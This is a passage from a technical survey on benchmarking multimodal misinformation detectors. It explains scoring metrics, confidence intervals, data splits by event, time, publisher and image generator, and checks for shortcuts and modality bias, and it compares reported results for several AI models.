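The calculation assumes that everyday true posts are as hard to judge as the ones in XFACTA. Xiao and colleagues picked real posts that resemble the fakes, and a model is probably less likely to flag a holiday photograph by mistake than a news report. A benchmark only gives error rates for its own kind of post, so anyone planning to use a detector needs to measure its false alarms on a sample of the posts it will see.

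Breaking down the results by type of fake has a related weakness, because a model that calls everything fake would get 100% on each type. Without evidence, GPT-4o caught 89.7% of XFACTA's deepfakes, 93.8% of its out-of-context images and 91.1% of its misleading texts, but these rates alone don't show three separate skills. Xiao and colleagues caution that GPT-4o's tendency to call doubtful posts fake inflates such figures, and they also examine its self-reported confidence.

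### Squared error on the VeriTaS scale

Accuracy treats all mistakes alike. If a claim is false, a model that answers "not enough information" loses as much as one that declares the claim certainly true. Rothermel and colleagues avoid this by having models give each claim in VeriTaS a score from −1 (compromised) to +1 (intact) and calculating the mean squared error (MSE):

MSE = (1/n) × the sum of (model's score − correct score)²

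Here n is the number of claims, and a lower result is better. Consider three predictions:

| Correct score | Model's score | Difference | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2/3 | 1/3 | 0.11 |
| +1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| −1 | +1 | 2 | 4.00 |

The MSE is (0.11 + 1.00 + 4.00) / 3 = 1.70. The complete reversal in the last row contributes 36 times as much as the slight understatement in the first. If the answers were instead sorted into three categories (compromised, uncertain and intact), accuracy would be 33%, since only the first answer falls in the right category. The mean absolute error, which averages the errors without squaring them, would be 1.11.

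A model can lower its expected mean squared error (MSE) by giving less extreme scores when it is uncertain. Suppose it assigns probability p to a claim being intact, and the correct score is either +1 or −1. The expected squared error for a score s is p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)(1 + s)², which is lowest at s = 2p − 1. With p = 0.8, the best score is 0.6, which gives an expected error of 0.64, compared with 0.8 for answering +1. Answering 0 to every claim gives an MSE of about 1, while answering −1 to every claim in a balanced set gives about 2, even though half of those answers are right.

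Rothermel and colleagues consider an MSE of 0.10 a reasonable threshold for an acceptable fact-checker. A system would have that MSE if it completely reversed one verdict in 40 and got the rest exactly right. The automatic labels had an MSE of 0.034 against human ratings, so differences between systems with an MSE below about 0.03 would mean little.

The table gives their results on the 1,000 claims from the first quarter of 2026, about half of which are false.

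| Model | MSE without search | MSE with search | MSE with search, image claims only | Three-category accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.453 | 0.183 | 0.134 | 89.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.632 | 0.275 | 0.250 | 90.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 (397B) | 0.887 | 0.318 | 0.263 | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.701 | 0.353 | 0.271 | 77.1% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.675 | 0.360 | 0.328 | 87.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.636 | 0.388 | 0.335 | 82.9% |
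| GPT-4o | 0.826 | 0.841 | 1.141 | 59.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.943 | 0.863 | 0.934 | 50.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 has the lowest error with and without search. Its error with search is equivalent to about one reversal in 22 claims. On image claims, it comes close to the 0.10 threshold.

The ranking by accuracy is different. Without search, Claude was 19 points less accurate than Gemini 3 Flash, but its error was lower because it made fewer confident mistakes. GPT-5.2 was also cautious, and with search it had a lower MSE than Gemini 3.1 Pro despite being 5.8 points less accurate. Which ranking is more useful depends on the purpose. A newsroom that has people check every doubtful claim would benefit from a cautious model, whereas a service that must label every post would care more about accuracy.

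Splitting the error by class shows that several models lean towards calling claims compromised. Without search, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an MSE of 0.049 on compromised claims and 1.210 on intact ones. Loki, a specialised fact-checking system, leaned further that way, with an MSE of 0.080 on compromised claims and 3.195 on intact ones when it used Claude Opus 4.6 as its underlying model. Its overall MSE of 1.638 is worse than answering 0 every time. DEFAME, another specialised system, had a much lower MSE of 0.282 with Claude, but Claude with a plain search tool did better still.

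### Scores on MMFakeBench, old and new

Liu and colleagues published the original MMFakeBench scores in 2024. GPT-4V, the best LVLM they tested, had a four-class macro-F1 of 48.8 on the 10,000 test items with a single question and 61.5 with task decomposition. Its two-class macro-F1 was 74.2 with a single question and 72.8 with decomposition. Decomposition therefore helped GPT-4V name the type of fault but not separate fake items from real ones.

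The human participants got 37.9% right with four classes and 56.8% with two. Calling everything fake would have scored 70% with two classes, because 70% of this set is fake. The participants may have expected far fewer fakes.

Two papers from 2026 include newer models. In *Probabilistic Concept Graph Reasoning for Multimodal Misinformation Detection*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro alongside their own detector. In *MM-VeriAgent*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind OmniFake, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.5 and other models with a single prompt and no tools.

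| System | Reported by | Two-class accuracy | Two-class F1 | Four-class accuracy | Four-class macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "cross-modal distortion" | (calculated) | 70.0 | 41.2 | 30.0 | 11.5 |
| Human participants | Liu and colleagues | 56.8 | 54.9 | 37.9 | 35.9 |
| GPT-4V | Liu and colleagues | 76.4 | 74.2 | 54.2 | 48.8 |
| GPT-4V with decomposition | Liu and colleagues | 75.0 | 72.8 | 61.0 | 61.5 |
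| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yang and colleagues | 50.3 | 53.9 | 46.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-5 | Yang and colleagues | 58.8 | 57.2 | 55.3 | 54.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Li and colleagues | 86.7 | 83.2 | 69.8 | 69.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | Li and colleagues | 80.6 | 79.5 | 71.8 | 69.0 |
| MM-VeriAgent (trained on MMFakeBench) | Li and colleagues | 83.2 | 85.1 | 70.4 | 71.5 |

The two results for Gemini 2.5 Pro differ by 36 points in two-class accuracy and 24 points in four-class accuracy. Yang and colleagues tested on a tenth of the data, or about 1,100 items, and Li and colleagues on 1,000. Accuracy on samples of that size would differ by chance by a few points at most, so something else must have caused the gap, such as the prompt, the model's settings or how the testers read the answers.

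Li and colleagues' figures are more believable than Yang and colleagues'. Yang and colleagues' two-class accuracy for GPT-5 is 17.6 points below the figure for GPT-4V, a much older model. They also report an accuracy of 31.2% for the open model LLaVA-1.6, whereas the three versions Liu and colleagues tested got between 62.5% and 69.5%. A model that always answered "real" would get 30%, close to LLaVA-1.6's 31.2%, so Yang and colleagues' procedure may have pushed the models towards that answer.

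By Li and colleagues' figures, the models have improved mainly at identifying the type of fault. Four-class accuracy rose from 54.2% for GPT-4V to 71.8% for GPT-5.5, while two-class accuracy rose only from 76.4% to 80.6%. Li and colleagues also quote 75.3% four-class accuracy for T²Agent, which gives the older GPT-4o a set of tools and searches through possible sequences of tool calls. Tools can make up for a weaker model, as decomposition did for GPT-4V.

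The comparison with Liu and colleagues' test results is only approximate, because Li and colleagues probably swapped the test and validation sets. They describe training on 10,000 items and testing on 1,000, which are the sizes of the official test and validation sets, respectively. The scores they list for GPT-4V with decomposition are also Liu and colleagues' validation scores. The swap would not much affect a model that was not trained on the benchmark, since GPT-4V's four-class accuracy was 54.0% on the validation set and 54.2% on the test set.

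Their two-class F1 column is less clear, because neither macro-F1 nor fake-class F1 fits every row. MM-VeriAgent's F1 is higher than its accuracy (85.1 against 83.2), which is impossible for a macro-F1 of the same answers. GPT-5.5's F1 is 79.5, but its accuracy of 80.6% on a set with 70% fakes implies a fake-class F1 of at least 83.9. The four-class column is safer for comparisons because they identify it as macro-F1.

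Other papers test on different MMFakeBench items. *Fact or Fake* uses the official test set, while *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection* uses a new split of all 11,000 items, with 2,200 for testing. *Cultivating Forensic Reasoning for Generalizable Multimodal Manipulation Detection* (2026) reports two-class results and copies its baseline scores from Liu and colleagues, so it compares a 2026 detector with models of GPT-4V's generation. Readers need to know the number of classes, the test items and the type of F1 to interpret an MMFakeBench score.

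### Confidence intervals

A benchmark is a sample of the items its builders could have collected, and a different sample would have given a slightly different score. For accuracy, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the measured accuracy and n the number of items. GPT-4o's accuracy of 70.8% on 240 posts has a margin of 5.8 points, so the interval runs from about 65% to 77%. The margin is 2.8 points for an accuracy of 70% on 1,000 items and 0.9 points on 10,000. Because of the square root, halving the margin takes four times as many items.

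The formula is unreliable for very small groups or scores near 100%. GPT-4o's 89.7% on XFACTA's deepfakes corresponds to 26 of 29 posts. For this score, the formula gives an upper limit above 100%, while the Wilson interval, a standard correction, gives about 74% to 96%. One more correct answer would raise the score by 3.4 points, so small differences between types of fake on this set are mostly due to chance.

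Macro-F1 has no equally simple formula for a confidence interval, so testers commonly use the bootstrap. They draw items at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, until the new set is the same size, then recalculate the score. They repeat this perhaps 1,000 times, and the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. For GPT-4o's macro-F1 of 69.6% on the 240 posts, it would run from roughly 64% to 75%. If several items share a picture or a claim, testers should draw whole groups of related items, because treating them as independent would make the interval too narrow.

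Two models tested on the same items should be compared with a paired test, which uses only the items that one model got right and the other got wrong. On Li and colleagues' 1,000 items, GPT-5.5 gave about 718 correct four-class answers and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 698. If GPT-5.5 alone was right on 100 items and Gemini alone on 80, the difference of 20 would be about 1.5 times its standard error (√180 ≈ 13.4), which could easily be chance. If the counts were 30 and 10, the same difference would be more than three times its standard error (√40 ≈ 6.3), which is strong evidence. Researchers can run this test only if they keep or publish the individual answers.

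On VeriTaS, the gaps between several models are also small. If all of Claude Opus 4.6's squared error came from complete reversals, the margin of error on its MSE of 0.183 would be about 0.05. Its lead over Gemini 3 Flash (0.275) is therefore probably real, but the results do not clearly separate Qwen 3.5, GPT-5.2, Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose MSEs range from 0.318 to 0.388.

Papers sometimes replace all this with a single statement of statistical significance. *MRAFnd* (2026), for example, marks all of its improvements as significant at p < 0.05. To interpret this, a reader needs to know which test the researchers used and whether it measured variation between items or between training runs. A significant result also doesn't show whether the baselines had a fair prompt.

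### Repeated runs

Many LVLMs choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts. Liu and colleagues reduced this variation by setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. This makes answers more repeatable but not more accurate, and commercial models can still give slightly different answers at that setting.

Rothermel and colleagues ran each model once. Much of the randomness in individual answers averages out over 1,000 claims, but a single run doesn't measure how much remains. Running the whole test five times and reporting the mean and standard deviation would measure it. The standard deviation would cover only the model's randomness, so a tester would still need a confidence interval for the choice of items. Even on a test of only 50 items, a model at temperature zero might give identical answers in all five runs, making the standard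 deviation zero.

Taking a majority vote over several runs, unlike averaging their scores, creates a new system that takes more compute to use. Xiao and colleagues tried voting on their 240 development posts with web evidence. It left GPT-4o at 88.3%, raised Gemini 2.0 Flash from 83.8% to 86.7%, and raised Qwen-VL-7B from 54.8% to 61%. Each figure has a margin of error of at least four points, so Gemini's gain may be chance. If a tester uses voting for one model in a comparison, the others should get the same number of runs.

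## Splitting the data: familiar events and new ones

A trained detector's score depends on how the items are split between training and testing. The simplest method is to shuffle all the items and set aside a random 20% for the test. In this in-distribution test, the test items come from the same sources, period and events as the training items. A new-event test contains only items about events absent from the training set. Detectors usually do much worse on new events, and their ranking can change too.

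### Near-copies on both sides of a random split

Popular stories produce many similar posts. Suppose five people share the photograph of the two Vietnamese siblings, each with a slightly different caption about the earthquake in Nepal, and a benchmark labels all five posts fake. In a random 80/20 split, if one of these posts lands in the test set, the chance that the other four do too is only 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. The detector will therefore almost always have trained on a near-copy of the test post with the same label. It can get the test post right by learning to associate "siblings" and "Nepal" with "fake", which won't help it detect the next hoax. Even if only two people had shared the photograph, a test post would have a near-copy in the training set 80% of the time.

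Real collections contain many copies of the same story. A random split of the 2016 MediaEval tweets would put about 357 of the 1,786 "Syrian Boy" tweets in the test set and the other 1,429 in the training set. Similar cases occur in Twitter15 and Twitter16, two collections of Twitter posts labelled true, false, unverified or non-rumour. *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks* (Wu and Hooi, 2022) reports that Twitter15 has 80 posts about the death of the actor Paul Walker, all labelled "true", and that 78 of them contain the words "paul walker". *The Surprising Performance of Simple Baselines for Misinformation Detection* (Pelrine, Danovitch and Rabbany, 2021) reports a false post about Steve Jobs that occurs 12 times word for word in Twitter16 and another five times with small changes. In that dataset, the word "Steve" is strong evidence that a post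 is false.

### Keeping each event on one side

The remedy is to assign whole events, instead of individual posts, to the training or test set. This is easy if the dataset records which event each post belongs to, as the MediaEval collection and PHEME do. PHEME is a set of tweets about nine news events that journalists labelled as the stories developed. *Enhancing Fake News Detection in Social Media via Label Propagation* (Zhao, Nakashima and colleagues, 2023) trains on 15 of the MediaEval events and tests on 2,000 tweets about other events. For PHEME, it uses the five largest events, training on three and testing on two.

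The Weibo collection has no event labels, so researchers have to infer the events. *Exploiting Multi-domain Visual Information for Fake News Detection* does this with K-means, a standard method for grouping similar items. With each post represented as a list of numbers, the algorithm starts with 200 centre points. It assigns each post to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its posts, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Whole groups then go to the training, validation or test set in a ratio of about 7:1:2.

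*Multimodal Emergent Fake News Detection via Meta Neural Process Networks* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) instead groups the Weibo posts with single-pass clustering. This method goes through the posts once, adding each to an existing group if it is similar enough and starting a new group if not. For Weibo26, Shen and colleagues group items by similarity of meaning and divide the groups 3:1:1 among the training, validation and test sets.

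Clusters only approximate events. K-means produces as many groups as the researcher asks for, whether the data cover 50 events or 5,000. With 9,528 posts in 200 groups, a group has about 48 posts on average. A large story may be split between two groups, one used for training and one for testing, and a group may combine several unrelated stories. A benchmark builder can check for stories that remain in both sets by finding the most similar training item for each test item and reading the closest pairs.

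Event splits also make the test set effectively smaller, because 2,000 tweets about a few events provide much less information about how a model will perform on future events than 2,000 tweets about 2,000 events. Wang and colleagues found that the share of fake posts differs greatly from one event to another, so the balance of real and fake posts in a test set depends on which events the builder holds out. Holding out each event in turn and reporting the spread of scores gives a better idea of the uncertainty.

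The images in the MediaEval Twitter data are even less varied than the events. There are fewer than 500 distinct images by one count, and Wang and colleagues found 514 for the 12,617 tweets in their version. A detector trained on this set therefore has very few images to learn from, however carefully the builder separates the events. By contrast, Wang and colleagues' version of the Weibo data has 7,606 images for 7,608 posts.

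Researchers split the same dataset in different ways, often without changing its name. Zhao and colleagues split Weibo at random because it has no event labels, but they use event splits for their other two datasets. Shen and colleagues keep the official partitions of older datasets where they exist and make event splits elsewhere. Each paper's results table therefore mixes different kinds of test.

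Comparing scores across papers does not show how much the split matters. *Exploiting Multi-domain Visual Information for Fake News Detection*, which uses the 200 clusters, reports accuracies on Weibo of 82.1% for EANN, a well-known trained detector, and 81.3% for MVAE, another trained detector. With Zhao and colleagues' random split, the accuracies are 79.2% and 71.9%. Near-copies should make the random split easier, but here its scores are lower. The two teams probably also differed in preprocessing and training, and Weibo may contain few copies. To measure the effect of the split, one team has to run the same detectors on the same data with both splits.

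### How events become linked to labels

Wu and Hooi did this for Twitter15, Twitter16 and PHEME. They also traced the false links between events and labels in these datasets to three causes:

- **Collecting posts by event.** Builders typically start with a fact-checked event, extract neutral keywords such as names and places, and search for posts that contain them. This produces many posts with the same words and often the same label. Events with more than five keyword-sharing posts make up over 70% of Twitter15 and Twitter16. The five largest events make up 96% of the posts Wu and Hooi took from PHEME.
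- **Merging sources to balance the labels.** Twitter15 and Twitter16 combine posts from several earlier datasets. All the posts that Twitter16 took from one of these have the label "true", and they also spread faster and attracted fewer comments and reposts than the others. A detector that models how posts spread can learn to recognise the source dataset.
- **Labelling whole events.** The fact-checking site Snopes rated a claim about Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 false because its picture was fabricated. The keyword search for that claim also found a tweet linking to an authentic Reuters photograph, and Twitter15 labels this tweet false as well.

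An event split removes most of the benefit of memorised keywords, but it doesn't solve the other two problems. Posts from a source that supplies only true items can still appear in both the training and test sets, as long as they concern different events, and the split doesn't correct wrong labels.

### How much scores fall on new events

Wu and Hooi tested eight detectors, none of which used images. Four read only text, and the other four also modelled how posts spread between users. They set aside 10% of the posts for validation and divided the rest 3:1 between training and test, once at random and once by event. They ran each detector 20 times and averaged the results. The four classes are almost equally common, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time.

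| Dataset | Posts | Events | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, event split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 1,490 | 298 | 74.0–89.2% | 30.5–42.8% |
| Twitter16 | 818 | 182 | 72.7–90.2% | 28.8–44.3% |
| PHEME (balanced sample) | 973 | 9 | 58.3–69.2% | 37.3–43.4% |

The ranges cover the eight detectors. On new events, the weakest barely beat guessing, and the best did about as well as a simple neural classifier. The smaller drop on PHEME fits Wu and Hooi's explanation, because journalists labelled PHEME's posts individually and a single event can contain several labels.

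Pelrine and colleagues found a similar drop on PHEME with nine language models that read only the text. They used the five largest events and three labels (true, false and unverified). With a random split, the best model, RoBERTa, had a macro-F1 of 87.7. When they trained on four of the events and tested on the fifth and largest, the 2015 attack on the newspaper *Charlie Hebdo*, RoBERTa scored 29.0, no better than guessing. BERT-Tiny, the smallest model, was among the worst on the random split but scored highest on the new event, at 36.5. This shows that a random split can be a poor guide for choosing a detector for breaking news, but a single run on a single event isn't good evidence that small models generalise better.

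The text-only results don't directly measure the gap for image-text detectors, but its causes aren't specific to text. A detector can rely on a repeated photograph just as it can on a repeated keyword. The gap would probably also be large on the MediaEval tweets, which have about 25 posts per image.

A random split can still be the right test for some purposes. Pelrine and colleagues point out that moderators sometimes want to find more posts about a topic they already know, such as the conspiracy theory linking 5G networks to COVID-19. For that task, a detector trained on earlier posts about the theory is meant to use the theory's keywords. But it is a mistake to report its score on a random split as a measure of how well it judges unfamiliar news.

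Wang and colleagues tested a situation between these two. Their detector trains on past events and then receives five or ten labelled posts about a new event, as it might if fact-checkers had already examined a few. With five posts, it was 86.5% accurate on Twitter and 81.3% on Weibo. EANN, adapted with the same five posts, was 70.0% and 76.4% accurate. Twitter posts about the same event often share pictures, so the five labelled posts may include the picture the detector has to judge. This is unlikely on Weibo, where almost every post has its own picture, so the Weibo figure is a better estimate for unfamiliar images.

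### Splits by time

A split by time trains a detector on older items and tests it on newer ones, as would happen in real use. It also guards against a detector using the date to predict the label, which is possible when a builder collects the true and false posts from different periods.

Pelrine and colleagues showed this with tweet IDs, whose first digits reveal roughly when a tweet was posted. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on only the first three digits. On Twitter15, it had a macro-F1 of 80.1, compared with 91.0 for the best published detector and 25 for guessing. On Twitter16, it came close to the best published result. The same method did no better than guessing on a set of COVID-19 tweets, so it is possible to build a dataset in which posting dates don't reveal the labels.

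Detectors can exploit a post's date even without its ID, because the words change with the news. Of the 28 posts in Twitter15 that contain "Clinton", 22 are labelled unverified, six are labelled non-rumours, and none are labelled true or false. Splitting by event might not remove this clue, since many separate rumours date from the same election campaign. Pelrine and colleagues suggest running the ID test on new datasets and, if it reveals a problem, replacing the real posts with others from the same period as the fakes.

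### Splits by publisher

A detector can learn to recognise publishers, just as it can learn to recognise events. Wu and Hooi found that most accounts in Twitter15 had posts with only one label, and they built a detector that uses an account's other posts to help classify each post. On the event split, it was about 14% more accurate on average than the best competing detector. Part of that gain may come from recognising accounts that appear in both the training and test sets, which only a split by publisher would prevent.

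*Yesterday's News* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2024) compares several ways of splitting one dataset, *misinfo-general*, which contains 4.2 million text-only news articles from 488 publishers, dating from 2017 to 2022. Each article's label depends on how the website Media Bias/Fact Check rates its publisher. The team trained the language model DeBERTa-v3, leaving most of its parameters unchanged, and scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, on which guessing scores about 0.

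| Articles held out for the test | Score on familiar kinds of article | Score on held-out articles |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Other years, same publishers | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Articles about COVID-19 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Smallest topics | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Publishers with the fewest articles | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 |
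| Conspiracy and pseudoscience sites | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Other questionable sources | 0.43 | 0.23 |

Testing on a new event, the pandemic, made no difference to scores on *misinfo-general*, even though new events sharply lowered scores on Twitter15. This is probably because the two datasets were labeled differently. In Twitter15, posts about one event share a label, so holding out events prevents a model from using the event to guess the label. In *misinfo-general*, articles from one publisher share a label, and the same publishers wrote about COVID-19 in much the same style as before, so a model could still use that style to guess the label. Benchmark builders should therefore split the data by whatever unit supplied the labels, as well as by event.

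Holding out the smallest publishers lowered the score by only about 0.1, perhaps because the training set still contained hundreds of others. When Verhoeven and colleagues trained only on the most prolific publisher in each rating category, the drop grew to about 0.5. Training on a benchmark that takes all its true items from a handful of news organisations, as XFACTA does, may be closer to the second case.

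Each model was trained on one year's articles and tested on all the other years, including earlier ones, so the results don't only measure performance on future news. Models trained on any year from 2020 to 2022 did almost equally well on the other two, but every model trained on a year after 2017 did poorly on 2017 articles. The mix of publishers also changed over the years, so the passage of time may explain only part of the drop.

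### Splits by image generator

For generated pictures, a new generator is the equivalent of a new event. MiRAGeNews trains detectors on *New York Times* stories with Midjourney pictures. Huang and colleagues' detector fell from above 98 to 85 when tested on other publishers and generators.

This design changes both the publisher and the generator, so it is unclear which caused the drop. Also testing *New York Times* stories with DALL-E 3 pictures and BBC stories with Midjourney pictures would separate the two effects. If the score fell only on the first of these groups, the generator would be the cause.

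Researchers can also undo such a split by accident. Sharma and Patil pooled MiRAGeNews's training, validation and test items and divided them again, 80/20. This put some DALL-E 3 and SDXL pictures in the training set, so the average accuracy of 91.7% for their best type of classifier is not comparable with Huang and colleagues' results on unseen generators.

### Training on one benchmark and testing on another

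Testing on a different benchmark changes the events, sources, period and fakes at once. Sharma and Patil did this on a large scale in September 2026, using MMFakeBench, MiRAGeNews and VLDBench. Their detectors use frozen encoders, which are pretrained networks that turn a picture or text into a list of numbers and do not change during training. Only a small classifier on top learns to tell real from fake, using the labelled items.

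The team combined five image encoders, five text encoders, three ways of merging the two, and three classifiers to make 225 detectors. They trained each detector separately on all three benchmarks, giving 675 ordinary tests. Testing the 675 trained detectors on the other two benchmarks gave another 1,350 results, and testing them with the text or the image removed gave 1,350 more.

The table shows the macro-precision averaged over the 225 detectors. With two classes, guessing would give about 50.

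| Test benchmark | Trained on the same benchmark | Trained on | Score after the switch | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMFakeBench | 73.2 | MiRAGeNews | 62.6 | 10.6 |
| MMFakeBench | 73.2 | VLDBench | 52.6 | 20.5 |
| MiRAGeNews | 88.3 | MMFakeBench | 63.3 | 25.1 |
| MiRAGeNews | 88.3 | VLDBench | 52.0 | 36.3 |
| VLDBench | 62.8 | MMFakeBench | 54.5 | 8.3 |
| VLDBench | 62.8 | MiRAGeNews | 49.3 | 13.6 |

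Detectors scored only 62.8 on VLDBench even after training on it, so their scores there could not fall far before reaching the level of guessing. The smallest loss, 8.3 points from MMFakeBench to VLDBench, is therefore not evidence that they transfer well. Four of the six scores after switching benchmarks are within five points of guessing. Accuracy was also poor, with detectors trained on MiRAGeNews getting 55.4% right on MMFakeBench, where labelling everything fake would get about 70%.

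Some of the loss comes from differences in how the benchmarks define "fake". A detector can succeed on MiRAGeNews just by recognising machine-made content, but that skill is almost useless on VLDBench, whose fakes are news-outlet articles that reviewers judged to be disinformation.

The detectors also read at most 64 tokens of text, roughly the first 50 words. VLDBench's articles are far longer, so the detectors judged them mostly by their openings. Models that read the whole article and have all their parameters trained might do better, but Sharma and Patil did not test any.

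Design choices that helped within a benchmark mattered much less after the switch. SigLIP, the best image encoder, led the runner-up, CLIP, by 1.8 points in the ordinary tests but by only 0.2 after the switch, which could easily be chance. The best text encoder also changed, from DistilBERT to BERT. Choosing the design with the highest in-distribution score therefore does little to improve a detector meant for unfamiliar data.

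### Changing the presentation of the same news

Another approach is to keep the story the same and change only how it looks or reads. *Drifting Away from Truth* (Li, Wu and colleagues, AAAI 2026) does this with *DriftBench*, a benchmark of 16,000 items. It tests whether generative AI, by making it easy to produce many versions of a news item, confuses detectors based on LVLMs.

The benchmark starts with 2,000 real and 2,000 mismatched pairs from NewsCLIPpings. GPT-4o rephrased captions without changing their meaning, and the image model FLUX.1 Redux produced new versions of the photographs. Three types of item are real pairs with a new picture, a new caption or both. A fourth keeps the mismatched caption of a fake pair but gives it a new picture. Two more combine a false story invented by GPT-4o with either an original photograph or a generated picture to match. With the two original types,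 this makes eight types of 2,000 items each. Three graduate students compared 160 altered items with their originals and judged that nearly all had kept their core meaning.

The team tested three general models (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen-VL) and three specialised systems built on LVLMs (CMIE, SNIFFER and LEMMA). All six could use evidence from web searches. The table compares results on the original pairs with results on the same captions paired with the new pictures.

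| Detector | Accuracy, original pictures | Accuracy, new pictures | Real items recognised, original pictures | Real items recognised, new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 83.3% | 64.4% | 75.6% | 35.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.3% | 72.4% | 89.2% | 53.5% |
| Qwen-VL | 73.7% | 63.7% | 91.1% | 62.7% |
| CMIE | 90.9% | 72.4% | 93.6% | 72.8% |
| SNIFFER | 84.3% | 73.5% | 93.2% | 76.0% |
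| LEMMA | 79.6% | 68.9% | 92.8% | 83.1% |

F1 fell by 14.8 points on average. GPT-4o mini, Claude and Qwen-VL labeled many more items as fake, so they caught a slightly larger share of the fakes but rejected many true stories. Rephrasing the text had little effect. New pictures also make evidence harder to find, because an image search cannot match a picture that has never appeared on the web. The detectors lost more accuracy as the evidence moved further from the original story.

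However, whether many of these answers count as errors depends on the labels. *DriftBench* labels a true caption with an AI-made version of the news photograph as real. Liu and colleagues' scheme for MMFakeBench would label the same pair a visual distortion, and therefore fake. One of the original photographs shows Prince Harry at work in an Apache helicopter in Afghanistan, and the altered version does not preserve his identity. A model could reasonably reject it as a news photograph of the prince. The students checked only whether the meaning had survived, not whether readers would consider the new picture honest. The drop therefore combines real errors with disagreement about what counts as fake, and the results don't separate the two.

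Li and colleagues also added made-up search results that supported the false stories or contradicted the true ones. This lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 64.4% to 44.6% and LEMMA's from 68.9% to 41.9%, while SNIFFER lost only about three points. In one case, Claude correctly rejected a picture of a horse paired with a caption about the trainer Nicky Henderson, but accepted the pair once the search results included an invented headline that repeated the caption. These results are better evidence of a weakness because they do not depend on how one labels generated pictures. All the general models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may be harder to mislead.

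### What a split means for a model that was never trained on the benchmark

In a zero-shot test, the model is not trained on the benchmark's items, so it cannot memorise an event from the training set. Splitting the data by event rather than at random should therefore make no difference to its score, except through chance and the mix of items. As expected, GPT-4V's accuracy is almost identical on the validation and test sets of MMFakeBench.

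Splits can still matter when a tester prepares the prompt. If the tester chooses it by testing many versions on a validation set that covers the same stories as the test set, it may suit those stories in particular. In few-shot testing, the solved examples act as a small training set. An example about the siblings photograph would give away the answer to another post with the same picture, so the examples should come from other events.

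Testers can also use a split to report scores for separate groups of items, such as a zero-shot model's accuracy for each event, publisher, generator or quarter. This requires no held-out data. Large differences between the groups would show where the model is weak, but they would not be evidence of a shortcut learned from the benchmark, because the model was not trained on it.

A zero-shot model has been trained on text and images too, but outsiders rarely know which ones its developer used. Verhoeven and colleagues faced this problem when they compared their trained detector with zero-shot models. Llama 3 8B, a small model, scored 0.25, below the detector's 0.46 on familiar years and 0.33 on unfamiliar ones. On a smaller, balanced sample of about 28,000 articles, the detector scored 0.41, while two reasoning models scored higher, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite at 0.46 and DeepSeek's reasoning model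 at 0.52.

The reasoning models' written deliberations often mentioned publishers and people whose reliability the models had already learned. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore warn that these scores probably overestimate how well the models would handle unfamiliar news. An article from a publisher held out of *misinfo-general*'s training set is new to the trained detector but may be very familiar to DeepSeek. For an LVLM, the closest equivalent of a new-event test is a set of claims dated after its knowledge cut-off, the date its training data should end.

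## Testing for shortcuts and modality bias

A detector can pass a new-event test by relying on a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the label in one dataset but has nothing to do with whether the news is true. An outlet's house style, for example, still works as a clue because it carries over from one event to the next. A related problem is modality bias, where the text alone or the image alone is enough to get the label right. A benchmark with strong modality bias can't measure whether a model compares an image with its caption. Most checks for these problems are easy to run. They give a model less information than it should need and measure how well it still does.

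### One-modality baselines

The basic check is to train the same detector separately on the text alone, on the image alone and on both. If a one-modality version does about as well as the full one, the benchmark provides no evidence that the full version combines text and image.

Papadopoulos and colleagues ran this check in their work on VERITE, using a small network on top of CLIP's image and text features as the detector. The table gives its accuracy in per cent. They trained it on each benchmark's own data, except in the COSMOS test, where they used news captions and Reddit titles.

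| Test data | Text only | Image only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MediaEval tweets | 74.7 | 83.7 | 80.5 |
| COSMOS | 72.6 | 64.4 | 66.9 |
| Fakeddit | 90.9 | 90.1 | 95.1 |
| NewsCLIPpings (caption-to-caption matches) | 50.0 | 53.7 | 84.0 |

On the MediaEval tweets, the image-only version beat the full version, as well as five published image-text detectors that scored between 71.5% and 83.1%. In one test, an image-text detector labeled the same picture "true" with each of three different tweets. Much of this is because the collection has few images and many of them are manipulated, so a detector can do well by judging the picture and ignoring the tweet.

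Some of the published detectors had apparently used the test set to choose their settings, and the scores in the table were obtained the same way to allow comparison. When Papadopoulos's team chose settings using part of the training data instead, the image-only version scored 81.0% and the full one 77.3%. The test set has only 104 images, so a gap of three or four points could be chance, but the result is still good evidence that the captions added little.

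On COSMOS, the text-only version scored highest with five of the nine training sets. In all five, a person had written the false captions or software had altered them, so the detectors could learn patterns in the wording. With the other four, scores were close to chance. The text-only version also had an advantage because some pictures in COSMOS are only loosely related to their captions. The researchers sorted 200 of its pairs by type of falsehood and found such pictures in 41%, including one with a claim that dead people had turned up to vote.

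A detector can still have modality bias even if it clearly outperforms its single-modality versions. On Fakeddit, the full detector scored more than four points higher than either single-modality version, but each of those was already about 90% accurate. NewsCLIPpings is the only benchmark in the table that requires a detector to use both inputs to do well.

### Using each image and caption in both classes

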